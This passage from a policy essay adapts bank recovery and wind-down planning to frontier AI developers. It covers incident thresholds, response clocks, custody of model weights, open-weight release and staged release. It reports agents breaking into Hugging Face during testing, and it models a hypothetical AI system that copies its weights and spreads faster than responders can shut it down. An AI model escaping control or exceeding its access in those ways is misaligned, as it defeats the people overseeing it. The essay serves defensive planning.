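| The developer runs out of money while its models are in use | Weeks | Custody of the weights, staff pay, the search for a buyer |

The second scenario matters because companies use their most advanced models internally before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that companies agree with governments in advance on emergency procedures for internal models.

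### Indicators and a clock

Companies' existing thresholds mostly concern what a model can do in tests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. But RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over a model should trigger an emergency response. The indicators below, which use invented figures, would cover models in use.

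| Indicator | Early warning | Recovery threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harmful uses that got past the safeguards | 10 a day | 25 a day |
| Serious alerts that staff could not explain within 30 minutes | 1 a week | 3 a week |
| Agent activity that no monitor covered | 1% | 5% |
| Answers that fail a daily accuracy check | 2% | 5% |
| Months of spending that the company's cash would cover | 18 | 9 |

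As at a bank, the right threshold depends on how long the recovery options take to carry out. Suppose the daily number of harmful uses doubles every two and a half days, and the developer needs five days to limit the model to customers it has vetted. To finish before harmful uses reach 100 a day, it must start when they reach 25 a day. If they doubled every day, it would have to start at about 3 a day, and false alarms would be common.

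The accuracy check addresses what Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls silent degradation. A model that scores loan applications may keep answering on time while its decisions get steadily worse because the firm has started lending to a different kind of customer. Monitoring that only checks whether the service is running would not detect this. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how wrong the answers must be for the firm to treat the service as having failed.

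The clock could have four steps, all counted from the breach of an indicator, before anyone has confirmed harm.

1. Within 30 minutes, staff either show that the alert is false or pause the activity. OpenAI already expects this for its most serious alerts.
2. Within 4 hours, staff reach a named executive, or a deputy, who can restrict or shut down the model.
3. Within 24 hours, the company tells its board, a public authority and anyone it knows the model has harmed.
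4. Within 72 hours, the executive records which corrections the company will make and when, or why it will make none.

The reporting deadline is set in hours because agents work through weekends. Even the banks' longer deadline might have helped OpenAI. If its security alert of Saturday 27 June 2026 had counted as a breach, OpenAI would have had to tell an outside authority by Tuesday 30 June, 11 days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The authority could then have asked why the tests were still running.

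### How much harm could the options prevent?

Banks combine their recovery options into one estimate in four steps, and the same steps work for an AI developer. In a hypothetical example, a flaw in a model on the developer's servers allows 100 harmful uses a day. In the unmanaged case, where the developer does nothing, there would be 3,000 harmful uses over 30 days.

The first step is to choose the options that would work in this scenario. The developer has listed a filter, vetted access, a return to an older model and a full shutdown. It finds that the older model has the same flaw, so it rules that option out. It keeps the shutdown in reserve because a shutdown would cut off every customer.

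The second step is to allow for overlaps. Alone, a filter that takes three days to build and stops half of the harmful uses would prevent 1,350, and vetted access that takes five days to set up and leaves 10 uses a day would prevent 2,250. The total, 3,600, exceeds the 3,000 uses in the unmanaged case because both options would stop many of the same uses.

The third step is to add up the combined effect day by day.

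| Days | Corrections in place | Harmful uses a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None | 100 | 300 |
| 4 and 5 | Filter | 50 | 100 |
| 6 to 30 | Filter and vetted access | 10 | 250 |
| **All 30 days** | | | **650** |

The corrections prevent 2,350 of the 3,000 uses, leaving 650. Without the filter, the total would be 750, so the filter prevents only 100 uses beyond those that vetted access prevents. Prompt detection matters more than the filter, because the total would be 1,550 if the developer noticed the flaw ten days late.

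The fourth step is to report a range over several scenarios. Suppose that rivals' models have the same flaw and half of the blocked uses move to them. The developer still sees 650 harmful uses on its own servers, but another 1,175 take place elsewhere, for a total of 1,825. The corrections have prevented only 1,175 harmful uses, so the developer's recovery capacity is between 39% and 78% of the harm.

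Whether that is enough depends on the harm. A shutdown that took one day would leave 100 harmful uses instead of 650. Preventing those 550 uses may not justify cutting off every customer if the flaw helps people write scam emails, but it clearly would if the flaw helps them design a pathogen.

### When rivals share the flaw

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that works on one model may well work on others. TestingCatalog (2026), a news site, reported that the weaknesses behind the US government's order against Claude Fable 5 were limited and also present in other companies' models, though the site may only have been repeating Anthropic's view. If the report is right, switching off Fable 5 left the same weaknesses in those other models.

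A developer that counts only the uses on its own servers would report a capacity of 78% in both scenarios. If every rival did the same, nobody would count the uses that moved between them. Bank plans have a similar gap when each bank assumes it will be the only seller.

The developer can reduce the problem by telling its rivals about the flaw. Suppose they all close it at the end of day 10. About 275 uses would have moved to them by then, so the total would be 925 harmful uses instead of 1,825. Warning them takes little more effort than a phone call, but companies would need a secure channel and an agreement on what to share, because a description of the flaw would also help an attacker.

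Mengesha's proposal would help here because companies would file their planned responses before a crisis. Mengesha points out that without this, companies might hold their most important conversations for the first time during an emergency. The authority that keeps the registry could also check whether one company's plan relies on another doing something it has not promised.

A recovery plan can also fail if the older model has the same flaw. A developer might expect that returning to it would end the problem within a day and limit harmful uses to 100, but the total would still reach 3,000 before anyone noticed. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update partly because the fault was new. A developer should therefore keep at least one fallback model that it trained differently, and test it against every serious flaw it finds.

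### Keeping critical customers running

Shelby applies bank-style planning to the firms that use AI. UK financial firms must already identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the longest or worst disruption they could accept. Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI systems by how important and how replaceable they are, then prepare fallbacks for the most exposed. The developer's plan would need the same information about its customers, including which ones provide emergency services or run power grids and how long each could manage without the model.

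The Fable 5 suspension showed how little time customers may have. According to a user's log in Willison (2026), access ended at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order reached Anthropic. An error message pointed users to an older model. A software project at the technology site ServeTheHome stopped at once because the older models were much less accurate at it. A hospital might need several days to discover such a drop in accuracy and return to its previous procedures.

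Fallbacks that work for one customer may fail if everyone needs them at once. In an invented example, a developer handles 40 million requests an hour, and its three rivals could together take on 10 million more. Each customer has tested switching to a rival and found that it works. When the developer shuts down, the rivals can't handle 30 million of its requests an hour, and an ambulance service may have to compete with people drafting emails for the capacity that remains. If critical customers need only 4 million requests an hour, the rivals could serve them all, but only if they had agreed to give those customers priority.

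Rivals may also rely on the same few cloud companies. Shelby notes that cloud infrastructure is more concentrated than the supply of models. UK law lets the Treasury bring suppliers under direct supervision if their failure would threaten the financial system, and commentators expect these to include large AI providers. But the power covers only risks to finance, so it would not help a hospital that relies on AI.

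If a safety failure drives enough customers to rivals, the developer could also run short of cash. It therefore needs plans for both recovery and wind-down.

The fallback during an AI developer's wind-down could be modelled on a bridge bank. A temporary company would keep one well-tested model running for critical customers while a court or an authority looked for a buyer. It would need the model's weights, the staff, a cloud contract that survives the developer's failure and enough money to cover its running costs.

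### Who gets the weights?

When a US company goes bankrupt, its property passes into an estate. Its managers or a trustee run the estate for the benefit of creditors, and the Bankruptcy Code lets them sell assets free of most earlier claims. Model weights could be among the estate's most valuable assets. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, if weights have any legal protection, it is usually as trade secrets.

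*AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) found few AI bankruptcies to learn from. Its main example is Builder.ai, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 after allegations that human programmers did much of the work it attributed to AI. The paper explains how courts would treat a company that adapts or rents someone else's model, but deliberately leaves out companies that both develop and provide their own, as frontier AI developers do.

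*The New Distressed Asset*, an article by two attorneys at the law firm Spencer Fane, covers the sale of a trained model. They say courts have not settled whether the weights remain usable if the company loses its licences to the training data. A buyer might also infringe copyright by using the model, even if a court approved the sale. The attorneys advise companies to specify in their data licences what will happen to the weights in a wind-down.

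Both articles treat model weights as property to value and sell. Neither considers whether the buyer could keep a dangerous model secure or would maintain its safeguards. A bankruptcy court's usual concern for creditors favors the highest bidder, who might plan to remove those safeguards.

Under bankruptcy law, if a company wants to sell personal data in a way that breaks its privacy policy, the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman to report on the sale. Congress could create a similar safety ombudsman for models above some level of capability. A privacy ombudsman can't veto a sale, though, and a report alone would be too weak a safeguard for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The buyer of such a model should have to get an authority's approval before it receives the weights.

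Custody and destruction are the alternatives to a sale. Destroying the weights is the most drastic correction that O'Brien and colleagues list. It prevents theft of the developer's own copies but is irreversible. It would also cut off critical customers, wipe out value for creditors and remove evidence that investigators might need.

Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly to avoid permanently ruling out options, according to *Model weight preservation*. Such a promise would probably not bind a buyer unless the court made it a condition of the sale. Someone must also pay to keep the weights secure after the company has stopped earning money.

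| Situation | Sensible default for the weights |
|---|---|
| A buyer can meet the security and safety conditions | Sell, with those conditions in the court order |
| No buyer yet, and critical customers still depend on the model | An independent custodian holds the weights and the temporary company runs the model |
| No suitable buyer, and the model is not especially dangerous | Keep one secured copy for research |
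| No suitable buyer, and the model could cause a catastrophe | Destroy every copy once investigators have finished |

These defaults work only for copies that the developer or its suppliers control, so they don't affect stolen or published weights.

### Paying the people who keep a model safe

The people who monitor a frontier model and guard its weights could probably find other jobs within days of a bankruptcy. So an AI developer could set aside six months' funding for them, the period US regulators recommend for a bank's critical services.

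Suppose a six-month wind-down needs 150 people at $600,000 a year each, and $55 million of computing for monitoring and security. It would cost $100 million. The money would have to sit in a trust that creditors can't claim, and staff contracts would have to offer bonuses for staying. Without a trust, the staff might have to wait for a judge to approve their pay.

This sum would not compensate victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion could bankrupt AI start-ups and leave victims with only part of what they were owed. The largest developers are now worth far more than that, so the argument fits smaller companies better. But victims could not rely on a developer's high valuation, because it would probably fall just after the developer's model had caused a disaster.

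US nuclear law caps operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself. Mengesha suggests that a developer post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when one of its own triggers was met. The bond gives the company a reason to follow its plan, while the wind-down fund makes sure someone is still there to carry it out.

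### Who could step in?

The FDIC can take over a failing insured bank and run it, but none of the EU, Californian or New York rules lets an official do the same with a failing AI developer. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company would have to carry out the order. If the managers had resigned or the staff had gone unpaid, the order might achieve little.

The US government has improvised. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the first known use of export controls of its kind. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter that lifted the controls relied on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. These are reasonable conditions for a restart,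 but Anthropic did not know them when it had to switch the models off. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what powers the government should have. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published on 3 June 2026, would strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. CAISI's job would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. On 11 June, the day before the order against its own models, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

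Neither proposal amounts to a resolution authority, which would need power over the company as well as its models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating AI developers at the company level, with rules that apply once a company spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing. A spending threshold would identify in advance which companies need a plan, as the $100 billion asset threshold does for banks.

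The lack of an authority is a serious objection to the wind-down half of the plan, but the plan could still be useful. Like a US bank holding company, an AI developer could plan for an ordinary bankruptcy run by its own managers. It could sign contracts now with a custodian, a cloud provider and a trust for staff pay, and file for bankruptcy while it still had enough cash to use them. The indicators, clock and corrections need no new authority.

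The contracts would not help if the managers refused to act. Only a legal power to replace them would help, and that power is dangerous because a government that seized a developer would control a very capable model. The law should require at least the approvals and court review that Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act requires, and should let the authority use the weights only to keep services running or to make them safe.

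### What to change and what to rehearse

Some preparation has to happen long before an incident. In the worked example, vetted access takes five days because the developer first has to find out who its customers are. If it already had a list, it might switch over in one day, and total harmful uses would fall from 650 to 390. Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5's American users too because it lacked similar information.

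The developer could also put its weights, security staff and the contracts for running its models in one subsidiary. A custodian could then take over that company instead of negotiating with several. Loan agreements should say that a lender holding the weights as collateral can't seize them without meeting the safety conditions. The developer also needs an accurate list of every copy of the weights, including those held by cloud providers and testing partners.

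The developer would rehearse the plan to check whether it works. It could time how long it takes to reach the executive on call at 3 a.m., to restrict a model to its approved customers and to produce the list of copies. It could also move a few willing customers to their fallbacks for an hour.

If a drill in the worked example showed that vetted access took nine days instead of five, the expected total would rise from 650 to 810, and the developer would learn this before relying on the lower figure. Mengesha would use results from drills and real incidents to update the scenarios.

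### Disputed thresholds, competition and paperwork

Banks agree on what a CET1 ratio measures, but AI developers have no common measure of danger. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, they contributed too little, even if they wanted to cooperate. Developers who disagree about which level of risk is unacceptable may behave the same way.

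Companies can set useful thresholds without agreeing on the danger point. Banks choose their own thresholds, within limits that supervisors check. Suppose one expert would act at 10 harmful uses a day and another at 40. The developer could begin with easier steps at 10, such as calling the executive and building the filter, and restrict customers at 40. Mengesha similarly argues that companies can tell one another how they would respond even if they can't agree on probabilities.

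Competition is a harder problem. A developer that restricts a popular model loses money and its rivals gain customers, while everyone benefits from the added safety. The case against acting alone looks even stronger in the worked example, because half of the prevented harm may move to a rival.

An authority could ask every developer with a shared flaw to make the same correction on the same day, much as the ECB asked all the banks it supervises to stop paying dividends in 2020. Those developers would gain no advantage over one another, and harmful users could not switch to one that hadn't made the correction. This would work less well for a flaw in only one company's model. Mengesha suggests offering lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts to companies that file good plans. These rewards might cover the cost of preparing, but probably not the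 loss of a large share of customers.

The plan could also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found formal compliance hid safety problems in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster and encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI developer could file a plan as unhelpful as Silicon Valley Bank's, especially if a regulator rewarded long plans.

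The best protection is to judge the company by what it can do. A regulator could ask it to demonstrate that the filter, the customer list and the fallback work, and spend little time on the written plan, which could be short enough for the person on the night shift to use. Kierans and colleagues also want companies to record their decisions about risk and the reasons for them. The record would show investigators why someone had let a test continue after an alert, and the person deciding would know that investigators might read it.

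## Which AI failures can no recovery plan reverse?

A bank can recover because its losses are financial, and people can move money, share losses and repay money later. In a bail-in, bondholders' debt becomes new equity, which absorbs the next loss just as the old equity would have. Even official mistakes are mostly repairable. If the courts ultimately rule that the Swiss supervisor was wrong to cancel Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, someone can still compensate the bondholders.

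Some of the damage from a banking crisis is lasting, though. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found in *Growth Dynamics* (2008) that countries' output losses after financial crises were highly persistent. The International Monetary Fund examined 88 banking crises in its *World Economic Outlook* of October 2009 and found that seven years after a crisis, output was on average close to 10% below its earlier trend, although growth had usually returned to its old rate. Part of that gap may not be a real loss, because a boom before the crisis can inflate the trend. But a bail-in only decides who bears a bank's losses and can't bring back the output that was lost.

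With AI, much more of the possible damage is of this lasting kind. Five failures leave a developer with only partial remedies.

| Failure | What the developer can still do | How long that helps |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes the weights of a model that proves dangerous | Take down the download page, publish a corrected version, warn defenders | Removal helps for hours or days, and warnings for months |
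| Someone steals the weights | Close the breach, alert the authorities and cloud companies, help trace the thief | Until the thief passes on a copy |
| A model gives someone dangerous knowledge | Block the user, alert the police and anyone who can prepare a defence | Until the user acts or tells others |
| A model causes deaths | Stop the model, keep the evidence, compensate families | Stopping the model can prevent only further deaths |
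| An AI system runs on computers the developer doesn't control | Cancel its credentials, ask the computers' owners to shut it down | Until it spreads faster than people can find it |

### Published weights

Two models that OpenAI released in 2025 illustrate the difference. It could reverse its GPT-4o update within days because it hosted the model. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. At that rate, about 100,000 downloads a day, people would already have downloaded the model about a million times if OpenAI had found a serious danger after ten days. Many of the downloads are probably repeats by automated systems, so the number of separate copies is smaller.

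OpenAI could have asked websites to remove the model, but it had no way to delete the copies. It could also have published a corrected version. That would have reached only the people who installed it, whereas a correction to a hosted model reaches every user at once. Even if 95% of users installed the corrected version within a month, the other 5% would include nearly everyone who wanted the dangerous one.

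Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the release of model weights "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so the admission comes partly from a developer with a commercial interest in openness. If a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, Tse, Galeev and colleagues write, the whole network of people who host, adapt and use it has to respond. Hosting websites are the most useful point of control, but people often upload modified copies without the original's restrictions on use.

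The evidence so far gives developers little reason to hope that safeguards inside the model would limit the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from a downloadable model than from a hosted one. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have consistently undone protections that developers added late in training, including some designed to resist tampering. They also found thousands of published text models that people had modified specifically to disable safeguards. Adapting a model for an ordinary purpose sometimes weakens its protections unintentionally.

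Removing dangerous material from the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models that had never learned a hazardous subject were much harder to teach that subject later. But a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and researchers don't know how to filter subjects such as computer security, where attack and defence rely on the same knowledge. The filtering also has to happen before training, long before any incident that would trigger a recovery plan.

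### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the developer's own copy intact, so the developer may not notice the theft. Once it does, shutting down its own service won't affect the stolen copy. The police might recover the thief's computer, but nobody could prove that it held the only stolen copy.

A stolen model is somewhat easier to contain than a published one. A thief may want to keep the model private, and the largest models need expensive computers and skilled staff to run. The developer can tell cloud companies what to look for, and researchers are working on hidden marks that would identify a model even after someone had modified it. Casper and colleagues say it is hard to make those marks both durable and unnoticeable. The developer has to act before the thief shares the file, because after that the stolen model is as hard to contain as a published one.

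In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

### Dangerous knowledge and deaths

If a hosted model explains to a user how to do something dangerous, the developer can block the next request, but it can't make the user forget the answer. Its best remaining option is to find out who the user was and what they learned. It can do that only if it kept records, which customers may reasonably dislike for privacy reasons.

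How much can still be done depends on the kind of knowledge that got out. A newly discovered software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so a prompt warning can undo most of the harm. Knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon doesn't lose its value this way. Companies that make DNA to order can make that knowledge harder to use by screening orders for dangerous sequences, but only if they are already screening when the order arrives.

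Courts award money to support the families of people who die, but no payment can reverse a death. US transport regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million, and they use that figure to decide how much to spend on safety beforehand. A developer that stops a harmful model quickly can reduce the number of deaths, so speed matters more here than anywhere else in the plan. A catastrophe that killed most people might leave nobody to compensate, a case that bank plans never have to consider.

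### A system outside the developer's reach

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they depended on models running on OpenAI's computers. A system that had copied its weights elsewhere and kept running there would be much harder to stop. No developer appears to have reported a system doing this outside a test.

The time responders have to act would depend on how fast the copies multiplied. Suppose one copy exists on day 0, the number doubles every day, and responders can find and shut down 100 copies a day.

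| Responders start | Copies running | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 32 | They remove every copy the same day |
| Day 7 | 128 | 28 remain, which double to 56, and responders remove those on day 8 |
| Day 8 | 256 | 156 remain, which double to 312 by day 9, and the total keeps growing |

Once there are 200 copies, the same staff can no longer remove them all. Starting on day 8 instead of day 7 turns a two-day clean-up into one that never succeeds. Real copies would need computers and money to run, so their growth would eventually slow, but nobody knows at how many copies.

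Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but publishing weights could still matter, because a system built on a published model could download its own weights to any suitable computer it found, without having to steal them.

### The value of being able to withdraw

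Economists have studied decisions like these since the 1970s, starting with land use. A government that builds on a wilderness can't restore it after learning that it was precious, but a government that leaves the land alone can still build later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry gives the cautious choice an extra value, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both papers treat the decision as all or nothing, and their argument applies when future benefits are uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and waiting will bring information.

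In a hypothetical example of how the argument applies to AI, a model yields benefits worth 10 a year. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 60 a year. One year is enough to find out whether it is dangerous. The developer plans for two years and has three choices.

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 – 6 = 4 | 10 – 6 = 4 | **8** |
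| Study the model for a year, then publish it if it is safe | 0 | 90% of 10 = 9 | **9** |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if it proves dangerous | 10 – 6 = 4 | 90% of 10 = 9 | **13** |

Hosting is worth 5 more than publishing now, because there is a 10% chance that the developer will learn of a reason to withdraw the model, and a withdrawal then saves 50 (the harm of 60, less the benefit of 10). Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value". A developer that compared publishing now only with never publishing would miss this value and would publish, because 8 is more than nothing. The value grows the longer the model would stay in use. Over ten years, publishing now is worth 40 and hosting is worth 85.

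Waiting is only slightly better than publishing, even if a year of private study is almost certain to reveal the danger. If the chance of discovery is below 80%, publishing now is worth more than waiting. Hosting is at least as good as publishing whatever the chance of discovery, and real use probably reveals more than private tests.

Hosting loses its advantage over publishing if the harm comes all at once. The example spreads the harm evenly over two years. Suppose instead that a dangerous model did all 120 of its harm early in its first year, as a pandemic might. Withdrawing it afterwards would prevent none of the harm, so hosting would be worth 8, the same as publishing. Waiting would still be worth 9, making it the best choice. Withdrawing a model can limit harm that builds up, but protecting people from a single disaster requires testing and safeguards before any release.

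Economists have since debated how far the theory extends to choices that are not all or nothing. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds more widely than most had recognised, but it fails when people are very reluctant to give up benefits today for benefits later. A hospital whose patients need a new treatment now is in that position. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, because a patient who dies before next year's model arrives can't benefit from it.

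### How long does a withdrawal last?

The example also leaves out that a dangerous ability may remain available after its developer withdraws the model, because another company may soon publish one that can do the same thing.

The research group Epoch AI combined results from many tests into one index to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching up with. Epoch's previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

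The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder on the kinds of question in public ones, and leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, have each estimated the lag from their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking, and CAISI measured both hacking and general ability.

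| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, best open models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

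These figures agree fairly well, and they change the example. If the developer needs a year to discover the danger, and a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after four months, then withdrawing the first model prevents almost no harm. If the developer discovers the danger in the second month, it prevents two months of harm and can warn the rival before the rival publishes. The warning could prevent much more harm than the withdrawal.

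So hosting a model does little good unless the developer quickly learns what the model has done. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took so long to recognise what their models had done that the delay would have used up much of a four-month lead. AISI describes such a lead as the time defenders have to prepare before an ability that exists only behind a company's controls becomes available without those controls.

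The lag is an average over past releases, and decisions by companies and governments can change it. If the leading open developers held back a particular ability, it would take longer to spread, but no plan should count on more than a few months.

### Does society adapt?

Supporters of open release reply that people adjust to new dangers. Banks replaced signatures with chips and codes, and software companies fix flaws. Suppose defences in the example reduce the harm a dangerous model does in its second year from 60 to a lower figure. Publishing now is then better than waiting a year if that figure is below 50. Hosting keeps its advantage unless the figure is below 10, which would require defences to remove more than five-sixths of the harm within a year.

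That may be realistic for spam and some software flaws. It's much less likely where defenders have to replace equipment or train staff. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' risk management, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Tse and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than published models do. They recommend that developers consider a society's defences when setting a threshold for release, which means the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another.

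Adaptation is a good reason to release a model's weights later, once defences are ready, but a weak reason to release them immediately. People can also adapt while the model is hosted, when the developer can still withdraw it.

### Who should be able to switch a model off?

If developers only host their models, a few companies and their governments decide who may use them. Published weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries run a model on their own computers, adapt it to their languages and keep their data at home. Researchers can also examine the model directly and check the developer's claims about it.

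Publishing a model's weights is permanent, and AISI counts it as a benefit that the provider can't then change or retire a model people rely on. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access within hours when the US government intervened, and they would have kept it if Anthropic had published the weights. The value of being able to withdraw a model depends on the judgement of whoever holds that power. If three companies supplied everyone, that might also be hard to reverse once their competitors had disappeared.

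To account for some of this in the example, suppose that publication makes the model more useful and raises its benefits above 10 a year. The developer could host the model for one year and publish it in the second if it proved safe. Publishing immediately beats this plan only if open access is worth at least 14.5 a year, about 45% more than hosted access. Open access may be worth that much for many small models, whose potential harm is also far below 60. For the most capable models, the argument about power is a strong reason to publish eventually but a much weaker reason to skip the year of hosting.

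This leaves out political harm, which nobody can quantify. Someone who thinks concentrated control over AI will itself become catastrophic would reasonably give openness a value above 14.5.

### Do open models help defenders more?

Defenders can run a published model on private systems and let it examine confidential code or records of an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated and said the industry should not publish dangerous abilities.

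An open model was useful in the Hugging Face case, but that doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers on balance, and some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Attackers have the advantage during that interval because one person can write an attack before millions of users install the update.

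Developers can give defenders a head start by offering a model first to security teams and to the companies whose software it can break into. This keeps most of the benefit for a few months. It does less for small organisations that nobody thinks to invite, which are often the worst defended.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Some published models become harmless with age, because people switch to better ones and an attacker gains little from the old ones. A new model that only matches what anyone can already download also adds little danger. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lighter checks for releases well below the frontier. They also warn that many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

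Even a permanent release is therefore not equally serious in every case. The largest models are also hard to misuse at first because few people have the computers to run them, but that protection is temporary. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer were a year or less behind the best models. So more people become able to run a model with a given ability while defences improve, and it isn't obvious which will happen faster.

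All this supports treating irreversibility as a matter of cost and time. A developer could estimate how much it would cost to undo 90% of a decision's effects after a day, a month and a year. Lifting a restriction on a hosted model would cost almost nothing at any of those points. Undoing a model's publication may be affordable for the first hour and impossible after a week.

### Staged release

A developer can open a model in steps, and stop at any step from which it can still turn back.

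| Step | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Yes |
| Hosted for approved testers | Security firms, researchers | Yes |
| Hosted for the public | Anyone with an account | Yes, at some cost to customers |
| Split between the user's computer and the developer's | Customers | Yes, while the developer's part stays secret |
| Download for approved users | Selected organisations | Only if none of them leaks it |
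| Published weights | Anyone | No |

Casper and colleagues describe the split arrangement as unproven. It slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The LLaMA leak suggests that a developer who lets approved users download a model should treat this as publication with a short delay.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, and Z.ai published the weights in late August. Z.ai wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected, although it had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic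 require organisations to register before using their most capable models to find and exploit security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The delay gave partners time to use the model to look for flaws before attackers had it. Two weeks was probably too short to discover an unexpected kind of misuse, judging by how long OpenAI and Anthropic needed. Z.ai would have lost some users with a longer hosted period. In the example, if open access is worth 12 a year and hosted access 10, hosting for the first year gives up 2 in benefits. It saves 4.8 on average in the second year, because there is a 10% chance of avoiding a net loss of 48.

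### Planning before the step

If a developer can't reverse a failure, its plan has to cover what it does before the failure happens. Like a bank's planners, the developer can assume a failure, such as the model it is about to publish proving dangerous three months later, and ask what it will wish it had done. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that irreversible release makes everything a developer does beforehand more important.

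Some precautions come before training, when the developer decides which dangerous material to leave out of the data. Tse and colleagues say that, before release, a developer should test the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded outsider could make from the weights, and judge the release by the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

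The developer needs to prepare for the other failures at different points. It can reduce the risk of theft by limiting how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can access them. It needs filters to catch dangerous answers before users see them. It also needs isolated computers and an automatic stop in case a system escapes, because people who start responding a day late may never catch up.

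Besides recovery indicators, a developer needs a threshold beyond which it will not take an irreversible step. This could be a level of hacking ability in the modified model or a number of serious misuses during the hosted months. The developer should write down the threshold and name the person who can refuse the release before the tests begin, because two weeks of testing would only delay the release if no result could stop it.
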